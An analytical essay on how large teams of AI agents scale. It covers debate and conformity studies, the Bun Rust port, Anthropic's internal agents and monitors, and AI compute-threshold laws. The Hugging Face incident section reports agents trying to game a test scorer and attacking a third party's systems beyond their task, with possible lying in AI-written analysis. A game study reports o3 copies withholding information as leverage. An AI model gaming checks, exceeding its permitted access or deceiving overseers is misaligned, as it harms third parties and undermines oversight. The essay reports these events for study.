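On the arithmetic problems, debate gave a c of 0.57 and a β close to 0. Self-correction gave a c of 0.34 and a β of about 0.25. Putting these values into the law gives the following effective team sizes:

| Agents | Debate | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 30 | 1.7 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 16 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.8 | 93 |

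The last two rows go far beyond the data, which stop at 30 agents. Within that range the law predicts well. When Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted it to teams of two, three and five agents, it predicted the results for teams of 7 to 30 with an average error of 5.5 per cent for Qwen and up to 12 per cent for two other model families.

On the multiple-choice questions, β was close to 0 in every condition, and a debating team of any size was equivalent to about 1.2 agents. Debate did not cause this on the MMLU questions, because copies of the same model tended to give the same answer even before they read each other's responses, with a correlation of 0.97.

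These numbers measure the variety of a team's answers, not their accuracy. Thirty agents who all give the right answer have an effective size of one, so a small effective size doesn't always mean a worse team. Wrong answers can also add variety. When Bertalanič and Fortuna looked only at whether agents were right or wrong on the same problems, β was near 0 in every condition, including self-correction on the arithmetic problems. Much of the growth in the right-hand column therefore comes from agents giving different wrong answers.

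The gain in accuracy was still large on the hardest problems. On GSM-Hard, where 10 per cent of answers were initially correct, self-correction raised the share by 18.2 percentage points and debate by 16.4. Debate used 10 to 45 times as many prompt tokens per effective agent. The placebo kept answers about as varied as self-correction did. Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that the agents gained from a second look at the problem but learned almost nothing useful from each other.

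They explain the low ceiling under debate by conformity. Suppose an agent in the minority adopts the majority answer with probability a each time it reads one. If it reads k colleagues in each of t rounds, then:

**disagreement left ≈ initial disagreement × (1 − a)^(k × t)**

The size of the team doesn't appear in this formula, so with k fixed, a larger team ends up as uniform as a smaller one. The formula also implies that reading four colleagues once has the same effect as reading one colleague in each of four rounds. In tests, such pairs of arrangements produced similar levels of agreement, except in some cases with only one round.

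Mixing models helped more than changing how the agents communicated. Teams with equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral agents had a ceiling of 2.9 effective agents on the arithmetic problems, up from 1.8 for Qwen alone, and 1.9 on the MMLU questions, up from 1.2. Even a mixed team of 30 was worth fewer than three independent agents. Using a larger Qwen model lowered the ceiling on arithmetic from 1.8 to 1.3. These results support Trammell's concern about the shared biases of today's instances.

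### Which tasks a team can divide

When agents divide labour, each does something different, so they don't need to disagree. The broadest test comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks that require an agent to act repeatedly and respond to what happens. The strongest models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One older model was no longer available for two benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design.

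Besides a single agent, they tested four kinds of team, mostly with three or four members:

- In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their outputs end to end.
- In a centralised team, one agent acts as an orchestrator, which hands out subtasks and checks the results.
- In a decentralised team, every agent exchanges messages with every other in rounds of debate.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also allows some direct messages between the other agents.

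The results depended mainly on the task:

| Benchmark | Work | Success, one agent | Change, independent team | Change, centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Entry-level financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on several websites | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Workbench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
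| Terminal-Bench | Command-line jobs | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| PlanCraft | Making items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

The changes are relative to the single agent, so centralised teams succeeded on 63.1 per cent of the finance tasks and 28.2 per cent of the Minecraft tasks. Decentralised teams did best at browsing (up 9 per cent) and office work (up 6 per cent). Averaged over all benchmarks and designs, using a team made almost no difference (down 0.3 per cent).

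Records of the runs show why the finance and Minecraft results differed so much. To analyse a merger, one agent could study news about regulation, another the company's filings and a third the effect on its operations, while the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent had to search these one after another and covered less material. In Minecraft, by contrast, one agent could make a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting it. The centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although both were available immediately, and only the third agent did necessary work.

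The Minecraft result shows that a team can do worse than one of its members, because the agents spend effort on coordination and lose track of each other's actions. Amdahl's law and the parallelisation exponent allow for tasks that gain little from more workers, but neither predicts this loss. A manager could avoid it by using one agent for tasks on which a team would do worse. Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model that picked the best design for 87 per cent of the combinations they had held back to test it. The model was much less successful at predicting success rates on a benchmark that was not used to fit it.

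They also propose a rule that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45 per cent of the time. The software and Minecraft results fit this rule, but two others don't. Centralised teams did badly at command-line jobs even though a single agent succeeded only 34 per cent of the time, and decentralised teams gained slightly at office work even though a single agent was well above the threshold.

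The statistics behind the rule are weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest. The term that tests whether extra agents help less on easier tasks is no longer significant after a correction for having only six benchmarks. The single agent's score remains significant, but that may only mean that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for a team. On the two software benchmarks, the rule matched 94 per cent of the results for individual models, so it may still be a useful rough guide.

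### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams, 7.8-fold in decentralised teams, 5.1-fold in hybrid teams and 4.4-fold in centralised ones. These figures are estimates, based on records of the runs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not counts of wrong answers. Independent teams failed on 63 per cent of tasks and single agents on 53 per cent, a ratio of about 1.2.

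The counts of particular mistakes are more informative. Single agents overlooked information they had already found in 16 to 25 per cent of cases. The rate was 24 per cent in independent teams, 11 per cent in decentralised teams and 8 per cent in centralised teams. In a centralised team, the orchestrator can notice an omission when it compares results, and in a decentralised team, another agent may point it out during debate. But teams also introduce errors when agents misread messages or duplicate assignments. Such errors occurred in 2 per cent of cases in centralised teams and 12 per cent in hybrid teams, where an agent could receive instructions from the orchestrator and messages from other agents at the same time.

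The program that combined the independent teams' work put all the outputs together, mistakes included, without voting, running tests or choosing between answers. The teams' poor scores are therefore not evidence against repeated sampling.

Mixing different models didn't solve the teams' problems either. In 13 trials on the browsing benchmark, centralised teams that mixed models scored on average 12.6 points lower than teams using only the stronger model. Mixed teams without an orchestrator scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger members. Bertalanič and Fortuna had combined models of similar size, whereas mixing strong and weak models adds variety but reduces the team's ability.

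### What happens as the team grows

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of every size from one to eight agents. The agents spoke in turn for three rounds, each reading everything said so far, and the first agent then wrote the final answer. Teams of small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, got worse with each added agent. Teams of larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, usually improved up to a certain team size and then got worse. On reasoning subjects such as abstract algebra and formal logic, Llama's accuracy was 27 points lower with eight agents than with one.

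A longer conversation might itself confuse a model, so Li and colleagues repeated the test with filler text that made every conversation equally long. Qwen's accuracy in abstract algebra still rose from 61 per cent with two agents to 73 per cent with four, then fell to 65 per cent with eight. But each subject had only 17 questions, each asked three times, so the fall between four and eight agents amounts to four answers out of 51. The pattern is more convincing because it also appeared in other subjects and in a second system, AutoGen, where accuracy in abstract algebra was 75 per cent with four or five agents and 50 per cent with six.

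Kim and colleagues found something similar in teams of up to nine agents. Teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while centralised teams of the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro improved little beyond five.

Larger teams also use more tokens than their numbers suggest. In the system that Li and colleagues tested, each speaker reads all the earlier messages, so the amount of reading grows with the square of the team's size:

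**messages read = M × (M − 1) ÷ 2, where M = agents × rounds**

Over three rounds, four agents read a total of 66 messages, eight agents read 276 and 32 agents would read 4,560. An orchestrator that passes on only what each agent needs can avoid most of this reading. Li and colleagues describe an earlier system, MacNet, which let agents pass information only to their neighbours in a network. Its performance kept rising as the system grew to hundreds of agents or more, and eventually levelled off. This result suggests that the early peaks depend a lot on how the agents communicate.

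The software engineer Frederick Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding people to a late project makes it later, because newcomers have to learn the project and everyone has to communicate with more colleagues. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested for the same effect in teams of 1 to 32 agents building web applications, such as an online shop or a library catalogue. Tokens used per agent fell as teams grew to about eight members, then rose, and Wu and colleagues treat eight as the most efficient size.

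That conclusion doesn't follow, because the customer receives one application whatever the size of the team, and total token use rose with each increase in team size. If the applications were equally good, a single agent was the cheapest choice. A larger team could still be worthwhile if it worked faster or produced better software, but the scaling test measured neither.

Wu and colleagues separately compared a team of agents with a single coding agent, Claude Code, on five applications. The team, which had a coordinator and specialised roles, completed 85.7 per cent of the required functions, compared with 82.0 per cent for Claude Code. The team used about the same number of tokens but took an average of 215 seconds instead of 160. Most of the extra time came from one application.

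### Doubling a team from 10 to 20 agents

Some work is easier to share, because every agent has its own tasks and only needs help from the others. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) built such a game in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*. Ten agents start with different pieces of information, out of a hundred in all. Each agent always has two tasks to complete, and each task needs four pieces that other agents may hold. Agents can request and send information without cost or limit, and their instructions are to maximise the group's revenue. A simple program that asks for everything it needs and answers every request completes 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

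With 20 agents, the amount of available work doubles too:

| Model | Tasks, 10 agents | Tasks, 20 agents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program | 204 | 400 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 293 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 204 | 1.5 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 187 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84 | 82 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 75 | 121 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 108 | 1.7 |
| o3 | 34 | 73 | 2.1 |
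| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 27 | 2.3 |

The gain corresponds to a parallelisation exponent of about 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.63 for Claude Sonnet 4. These values are at or above the high end of the range forecasters use, but they come from a single doubling, with only a few runs per model, on work that is unusually easy to divide. Research on one hard problem would probably give lower values. The two ratios above 2 come from the models with the lowest scores and may be partly luck.

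Coordination became harder in the larger teams. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent 4.3 messages per completed task instead of 3.1, and Claude Sonnet 4 sent 5.9 instead of 3.5. Yadav and colleagues also report that "pipeline efficiency" for Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 99.8 per cent with ten agents to 73.2 per cent with twenty. This comparison is misleading, because the first figure is the share of ready tasks that the agents submitted, while the second matches the total number of tasks divided by 400.

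The game tested cooperation, and some capable models failed it. Ten copies of OpenAI's o3 completed 17 per cent as many tasks as the simple program, compared with 50 per cent for the weaker o3-mini. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated half of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95 per cent, so it understood the game well enough. When software made the requests and o3 answered them, o3 reached only 15 per cent.

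The agents' private notes suggest that this was deliberate. About 39 per cent of o3's notes mention withholding information, using it as leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first, and one describes a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never wrote such notes. A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece of information sent almost tripled the number of tasks that o3 completed.

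Some of these copies bargained with each other, even though they had the same parameters and the same stated goal and lost nothing by helping. Arguments for highly productive AI workforces often assume that copies of one model will cooperate better than people do. The success of such a small bonus suggests that developers could correct this particular tendency to bargain fairly easily.

### Whether teams and single agents had equal budgets

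A team that uses ten times as many tokens as a single agent should do better, even if working as a team contributes nothing. The experiments differ in how far they control for this:

| Study | Largest team | Models | Total tokens held equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 9, mostly 3 or 4 | Nine commercial models, up to GPT-5 | Stated, but other figures conflict |
| Bertalanič and Fortuna | 30 | Mostly open models, 7 to 32 billion parameters | No |
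| Li and colleagues | 8 | Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, up to 72 billion | No |
| Yadav and colleagues | 20 | Eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | No |
| Wu and colleagues | 32 | Kimi K2 | No |

Kim and colleagues state that single agents and teams used the same number of tokens, 4,800 per attempt on average, but elsewhere they put the teams' budgets at 1.6 to 6.2 times the single agent's. Their figures for successes per thousand tokens imply that a centralised team used about three times as many tokens as one agent. Some of the large gain in financial analysis may therefore come from the extra tokens. The drop in performance in Minecraft looks worse if the teams had more tokens.

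Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela that did give single agents and teams equal budgets for thinking. Its title reports that single agents outperformed teams on questions that take several steps of reasoning.

Equal total budgets are the right test for a customer who wants the most from a fixed number of tokens. A laboratory with millions of spare instances can instead give each agent a full budget, and wants to know how much sooner or better the agents will do the work. Splitting 4,800 tokens among four agents leaves each with only 1,200, which may explain part of their trouble with planning.

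### How far the results extend

The tasks in these experiments were short. In METR's tests, GPT-5 used at least twenty times as many tokens on a task that takes a person an hour as Kim and colleagues report for an average attempt. On a job lasting weeks, the time spent explaining the work to another agent would be a much smaller share of the total, and there would be more independent parts to hand out. A long job also gives agents more chances to build on one another's mistakes.

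Most of the models in these studies were from 2025 or earlier. Newer models can do more alone, which leaves less for a team to add on the same tasks. The larger models that Bertalanič and Fortuna tested also agreed with each other more. But a more capable model can take on harder work, where it may again need help, and it may be better at directing other agents. None of these studies trained a model specifically to lead other agents. Kim and colleagues also gave every team the same prompts, whatever its design, and acknowledge that this could have affected the results.

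The teams were also far smaller than the populations in the forecasts. Going from 32 agents to Epoch AI's median of 7 million workers would take nearly 18 more doublings, and results from the first five are weak evidence about the rest. Ng expects that very many agents will be able to work productively in parallel, as people can, but *Agents Running in Parallel Get There Faster* contains no measurements.

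Trammell proposed giving one research problem to groups of increasing size, which would test this more directly, but none of the five studies did so. They used tasks with known answers or fixed requirements, whereas a research team also has to decide what to try next and recognise a good result.

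## Large groups of agents observed in use

The controlled experiments used at most 32 agents, while companies already run hundreds or thousands at once on real work. The recorded jobs are much longer than those in the experiments, but nobody has repeated the same job with fewer agents or a weaker model for comparison. We therefore have to rely on the details of each case to separate the effect of the number of agents from that of the model's ability.

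### Sixty-four agents rewriting Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. Anthropic bought it in December 2025, and its creator, Jarred Sumner, now works there. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, and the new version passed all of Bun's tests 11 days after he started.

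He ran about 50 workflows, each of which assigned tasks to instances of Claude in a loop. Typically, one instance wrote or repaired code, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the writer's reasoning, which made them less likely to accept the writer's errors. At the peak, 64 instances ran at once, in four groups of 16.

Sumner thinks that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, or roughly 6,000 hours of work. Sixty-four agents running day and night for 11 days would have worked for almost 17,000 hours. By these estimates, an agent did about as much in an hour as an engineer would have done in 20 minutes, or somewhat more if fewer than 64 agents were running for much of the time. The agents finished the port about 33 times as fast as Sumner's hypothetical team would have because there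 were more of them and they didn't stop at night. Individual agents were probably no faster than people, at least when their waiting and reviewing time is included.

The agents wrote 690 million tokens, or about 920,000 for each day an engineer would have worked. This is within the range of 0.8 to 8 million tokens per working day that Epoch AI derived from METR's tests. By Epoch's other conversion, based on the speed of human thought, the same output would equal more than 11 years of an engineer's work instead of three. The port is therefore evidence for the lower estimates of how many workers a stock of chips can replace, although it is only one project and the three-year figure is Sumner's guess.

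The agents also read about 78 billion tokens, more than a hundred times as many as they wrote, and 92 per cent of those they read came from the cache. All this would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices. A software engineer might cost $50 to $100 an hour, so 6,000 hours would cost between $300,000 and $600,000.

### Writing the code and making it work

Writing the code was the fastest part of the project. According to Sumner's log, the agents added about 760,000 lines in the first nine hours, none of which worked yet. They then spent more than nine days getting the program to compile (turning the code into a form a computer can run) and pass its tests. If the agents had written the first draft instantly, the port would have finished less than half a day sooner.

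kiriz, in *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, analysed the same log and found that the agents typically saved a new change every nine seconds, while compiling took minutes. Sumner had told them not to run the compiler themselves because it would have slowed everyone down. Instead, a workflow compiled each part of the program once and divided the resulting errors, about 16,000 in all, among the 64 agents.

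The agents also got in each other's way. Two minutes after Sumner started the full translation, one agent set aside unsaved changes in the shared files, another brought them back, and another erased them. He banned the commands responsible and gave each group of 16 agents its own copy of the files. Later, a slow search could freeze the disk for minutes because he had forgotten to pay for a faster disk. His workflows and written rules are examples of what Trammell calls parallelisation technology, and without them the extra agents would have been useless or harmful.

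Few large projects suit many agents as well as translating Bun from Zig to Rust. The program was already divided into 1,448 files, and the agents had an original to copy for each one. Bun's tests make over a million checks and don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so the agents could use them to tell whether a translation worked. Even so, the tests and the reviewers missed 19 known faults. Most were in code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently, and reviewers running on the same model might all miss that kind of mistake.

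The model's ability mattered as well. Sumner did not expect the port to work when he began, and he describes it as the limit of what is possible today. If a model could not repair the harder errors, running more copies of it would presumably not have helped. But he did not try an older model, so we don't know how much of the success was due to the new one.

The result is at least good enough for everyday use. Sumner says Anthropic's Claude Code has run on the new version since June, and Willison (2026) found evidence of this in his own copy.

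### 30,000 agents at Anthropic

Anthropic runs far more agents than this in its daily work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Anthropic published the figure in September, with a prototype index of how much of its AI research Claude does.

The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 3, AI can do large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, Claude "leads" and can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26 per cent of its AI research and development at level 4 in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at level 3 or 4, and none was at level 5.

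Anthropic's research has sped up much less than one might expect from these numbers. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that, in a risk assessment published in August, the company considered its research significantly faster with AI but did not yet believe that AI had doubled its speed.

Amdahl's law shows why the two findings are compatible. Claude leads 26 per cent of the work. If that share took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, so the actual speedup could be higher.

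Other measures from Anthropic give larger gains. VibeCodeHQ summarises two of them from the company's paper *When AI builds itself*:

| Measure | Compared with | Gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer, spring 2026 | Engineers in 2021 to 2025 | 8 times | Count of code |
| Output per person, March 2026 | Working without AI | About 4 times | Median guess of 130 staff |
| Speed of AI research, August 2026 | Working without AI | Less than 2 times | Company's judgement |

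The gains are smaller on measures closer to research progress. An engineer with agents can write tests, tools and experimental versions that nobody would have bothered with before, so producing eight times as much code doesn't mean doing eight times as much useful work. More code also doesn't increase the supply of chips for experiments, and most of the researchers Forethought interviewed considered that supply the main limit.

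The staff's guess may be the weakest of the three measures. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an earlier Anthropic report, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like this one.

If code were a fair measure of research labour, an eightfold increase in code that less than doubled progress would imply a parallelisation exponent below one third, while forecasters rarely use values below 0.4. But the exponent describes the effect of adding workers, and the comparison periods in the table differ, so I take this only as a sign that the more optimistic values need better evidence.

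It is also unclear whether the 30,000 agents work as a team. Nothing Anthropic has published suggests that they share one project, and many could be doing small, unrelated jobs. Chips probably don't limit their number. By Epoch AI's estimate, Anthropic already had about 40 H100-equivalents per agent at the end of 2025, although it also needed those chips for customers, training and experiments.

Anthropic analysed more than a billion of its agents' decisions in August. If all of them came from this platform, an average agent made one about every 80 seconds. At this scale, the company needs AI to supervise its agents. An automatic monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 over the month. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them.

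Anthropic expects much larger gains later. In one of its scenarios, AI does most of the development while people still choose the direction, and companies of 100 people do the work of organisations with 100,000, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

### More code than finished software

Field studies outside the AI companies also find large gains in code output. He et al. (2026) found that the number of pull requests, which are changes programmers propose to a shared body of code, rose to 2.09 times the baseline. A pull request is still an intermediate product, since someone has to review it and may reject it.

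Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent and software releases by 30 per cent. If both figures applied to the same programmers, each doubling of activity would have led to roughly 19 per cent more releases. The gap between activity and releases may be smaller, because 180 per cent is the largest gain they found rather than the average. Counting releases also understates the benefit if each release contains more or better work than before.

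### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found one another and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the events from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages.

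From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a test program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret code, called a flag. But the test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken into this way. Agents given impossible tasks began to look for ways to cheat.

The agents all installed software from the same internal store, where some noticed traces of other agents. On the evening of 8 July, one agent used the store to post a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

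### How the agents shared the work

The agents had different tasks, but a general way to deceive the scoring program would have helped them all. The morning after the first message, the agent that had posted it handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer assigned several lines of research to hundreds of other agents, which often passed parts of their work on. While the newcomer was active, it sent roughly 10 per cent of all assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work from the newcomer, either directly or through other agents.

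Within four days, the agents had developed many habits of a human organisation. They named an owner for each shared file, asked one another to wait while somebody was working, and vetoed plans. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign important messages cryptographically.

The agents also ran into a problem that Li and colleagues found in teams of eight, which was the amount each agent had to read. By the second evening, the list of messages had grown to 14 megabytes, and an agent would have had to process several million tokens to read all of it. Two agents independently thought of setting up personal mailboxes, and others then copied them.

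The coordination often failed. Agents overwrote each other's files and set off false alarms. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan before going ahead. Another volunteered for an experiment that apparently ended that agent's run permanently, and the rest had to warn each other not to repeat the experiment.

Even so, Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached, however long it ran. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can't see how the scoring program treats that answer. Agents in the group could leave small programs on the board that reported to the others after the agents themselves had stopped. Wijk and colleagues also say it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them.

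Some agents risked failing their own tasks for experiments like these. One, which had a large budget left but believed it had already spoiled its chances, concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Wijk and colleagues found a few cases of agents trading favours but no sign that agents tried to free-ride on the others' work. The copies of o3 in Yadav and colleagues' game were much less generous. One OpenAI researcher suggested that the company had trained the July agents to collaborate in certain situations, which could explain some of the difference.

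### A mistake that the whole group shared

Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, but they didn't think this was enough. They concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. Most of the group's later research was about getting round this second check.

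OpenAI had not included the check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, any agent could have earned full marks by submitting the flag it had calculated. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days on an obstacle that did not exist, and that work led to the attack on Hugging Face.

Effective team size helps to explain this. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were instances of one model, and they relied on the same paper. The 1,200 agents were little better than one at understanding how the scorer worked. They did better at searching for weaknesses, where one agent's success was enough and the others could confirm it by repeating it.

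### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Wijk and colleagues infer that the agents mainly hoped to learn how the scorer worked, perhaps from records of earlier ExploitGym runs. They had an AI system read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list every motive it could find in their reasoning:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
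| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the test program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The same system classified the main motive of about 60 of the 100 agents as understanding the scorer, and of about 30 as finding solutions or other agents' attempts. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications in detail. They found that many agents had no clear idea of how the attack would help and hoped to find something interesting.

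The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One refused to take part. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. Many dropped other lines of research to join, much as agents in Bertalanič and Fortuna's debates adopted the majority's answer.

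### What number added to the attack

Individual agents made the decisive discoveries. One found working Hugging Face passwords on the internet on 10 July and a serious weakness in the company's systems early the next morning. Hundreds of agents then began working on the problem, and about 11 hours after the weakness was found, another agent gained much deeper access.

A large group has more chances of making such a discovery, as in repeated sampling. The successful agent can also tell the others at once, so hundreds of them can start from its result.

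All of this required agents able to find and use such weaknesses. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a highly capable research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that the company used only internally. OpenAI also calls this model highly persistent, and some instances of it had enough budget to run for days. The attack therefore combined a large number of agents with high ability and a great deal of thinking by each one.

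The agents also succeeded partly because of other people's mistakes. Hugging Face passwords were on the internet, and the internal store let agents communicate when they should have been isolated. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards for the test. According to the contents list of OpenAI's technical report, the company's product safeguards would have detected the incident as unsafe.

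Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators don't know why. Until then, the group had found no general way to deceive the scorer. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July.

### How reliable the reconstruction is

The evidence on this incident is more independent than the figures for Bun or Anthropic's own agents, because outsiders read the original records. But OpenAI chose which dates they could examine, supplied the data and could remove confidential details from their report. Their investigation did not cover anything after 13 July, although agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems after that date.

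The investigators could not read everything, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They gave most of the reading to groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. These agents overlooked data, invented differences between datasets and often accepted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. About 5 per cent of the attackers were also instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had lied in its analysis. The investigators think a careful human researcher would have made fewer errors, but that they could not have covered so much material in six days without AI.

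OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the same test, and only about 1,200 used the main message board. The others may serve as a partial comparison group, but nobody has published what they achieved alone. The comparison would also need care, because the agents that found the board usually had impossible tasks, which gave them more reason to search for a way to cheat.

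## What number and speed mean for capability thresholds

Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face were instances of one model. Laws and company rules on advanced AI focus on the model, and set two kinds of threshold for when it needs special care. A **compute threshold** is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. A **capability threshold** is a stated level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which a developer has to strengthen its safeguards.

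Legislators set compute thresholds, but AI companies set most capability thresholds themselves, in documents called safety frameworks. Under California's SB 53, a developer must publish a framework if its model exceeds the law's compute threshold and its annual revenue exceeds $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses capability thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the developer chooses the thresholds.

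A model's training compute is the same whether one copy is running or a million, but its capabilities depend partly on how many copies work on a problem and for how long. The model can therefore cross a capability threshold without further training.

### What the laws count

| Law | Training compute above | Status | Role of running compute, instances or speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Not in the threshold, but the Commission can consider scalability and number of users |
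| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Enacted September 2025 | No amount set, but some duties cover extensive internal use |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | From January 2027 | Not in the threshold |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10²⁶ FLOP | From January 2027 | Not in the threshold |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in 2025 | Reports on large training clusters, measured in FLOP/s |

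Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the EU presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its provider then has to test the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider can try to show that its model lacks these capabilities, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

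Number matters most in these designations. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the Commission can consider a model's autonomy, scalability, tools and number of users. Under the annex that lists the criteria, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. But the number of users is a poor measure of the number of running instances. Ten thousand businesses might each send a few requests a day, while a laboratory with no customers could run 30,000 agents on its own research.

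The American state laws use nearly identical definitions. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York counts the original training run and any later modifications. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same threshold for Illinois. The Illinois law is also the first in the United States to require yearly independent audits of large developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

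New York's frontier AI law does not treat companies that only use, deploy or host other developers' models as frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A company could therefore run a million instances of another developer's model without having any duties under the law.

New York also dropped a clause that would have covered some models suited to running in large numbers. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the original act applied to any model distilled from a frontier model. Distillation trains a new model, usually smaller and cheaper to run, to imitate an existing one. Under the amended act, only the new model's training compute counts.

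California's law comes closest to regulating large populations of AI instances inside a company. A large developer has to review its risk assessments before it uses a frontier model "extensively internally", and it normally has to send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. The law does not set a number of agents or an amount of compute at which use becomes extensive. Its definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It is unclear whether a million instances each stealing $1,100 would count as a single incident.

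In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) says that neither the EU Act nor the 2023 US order addresses inference. That is correct for their thresholds on models, but the order also required companies to report training clusters with a theoretical capacity above 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Even using a tenth of that capacity, such a cluster could run a model with 100 billion active parameters at 50 million tokens per second. By Davidson's measure of ten tokens per second per worker, that is five million workers. Although the order was meant to find training runs, it would also have given the government some information about possible AI populations.

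Some inference counts towards the EU threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that the EU includes compute that a developer uses to generate synthetic training data. When a model writes a trillion tokens to train its successor, the compute counts towards the successor's total, but it would not count if the model wrote the same number of tokens for customers.

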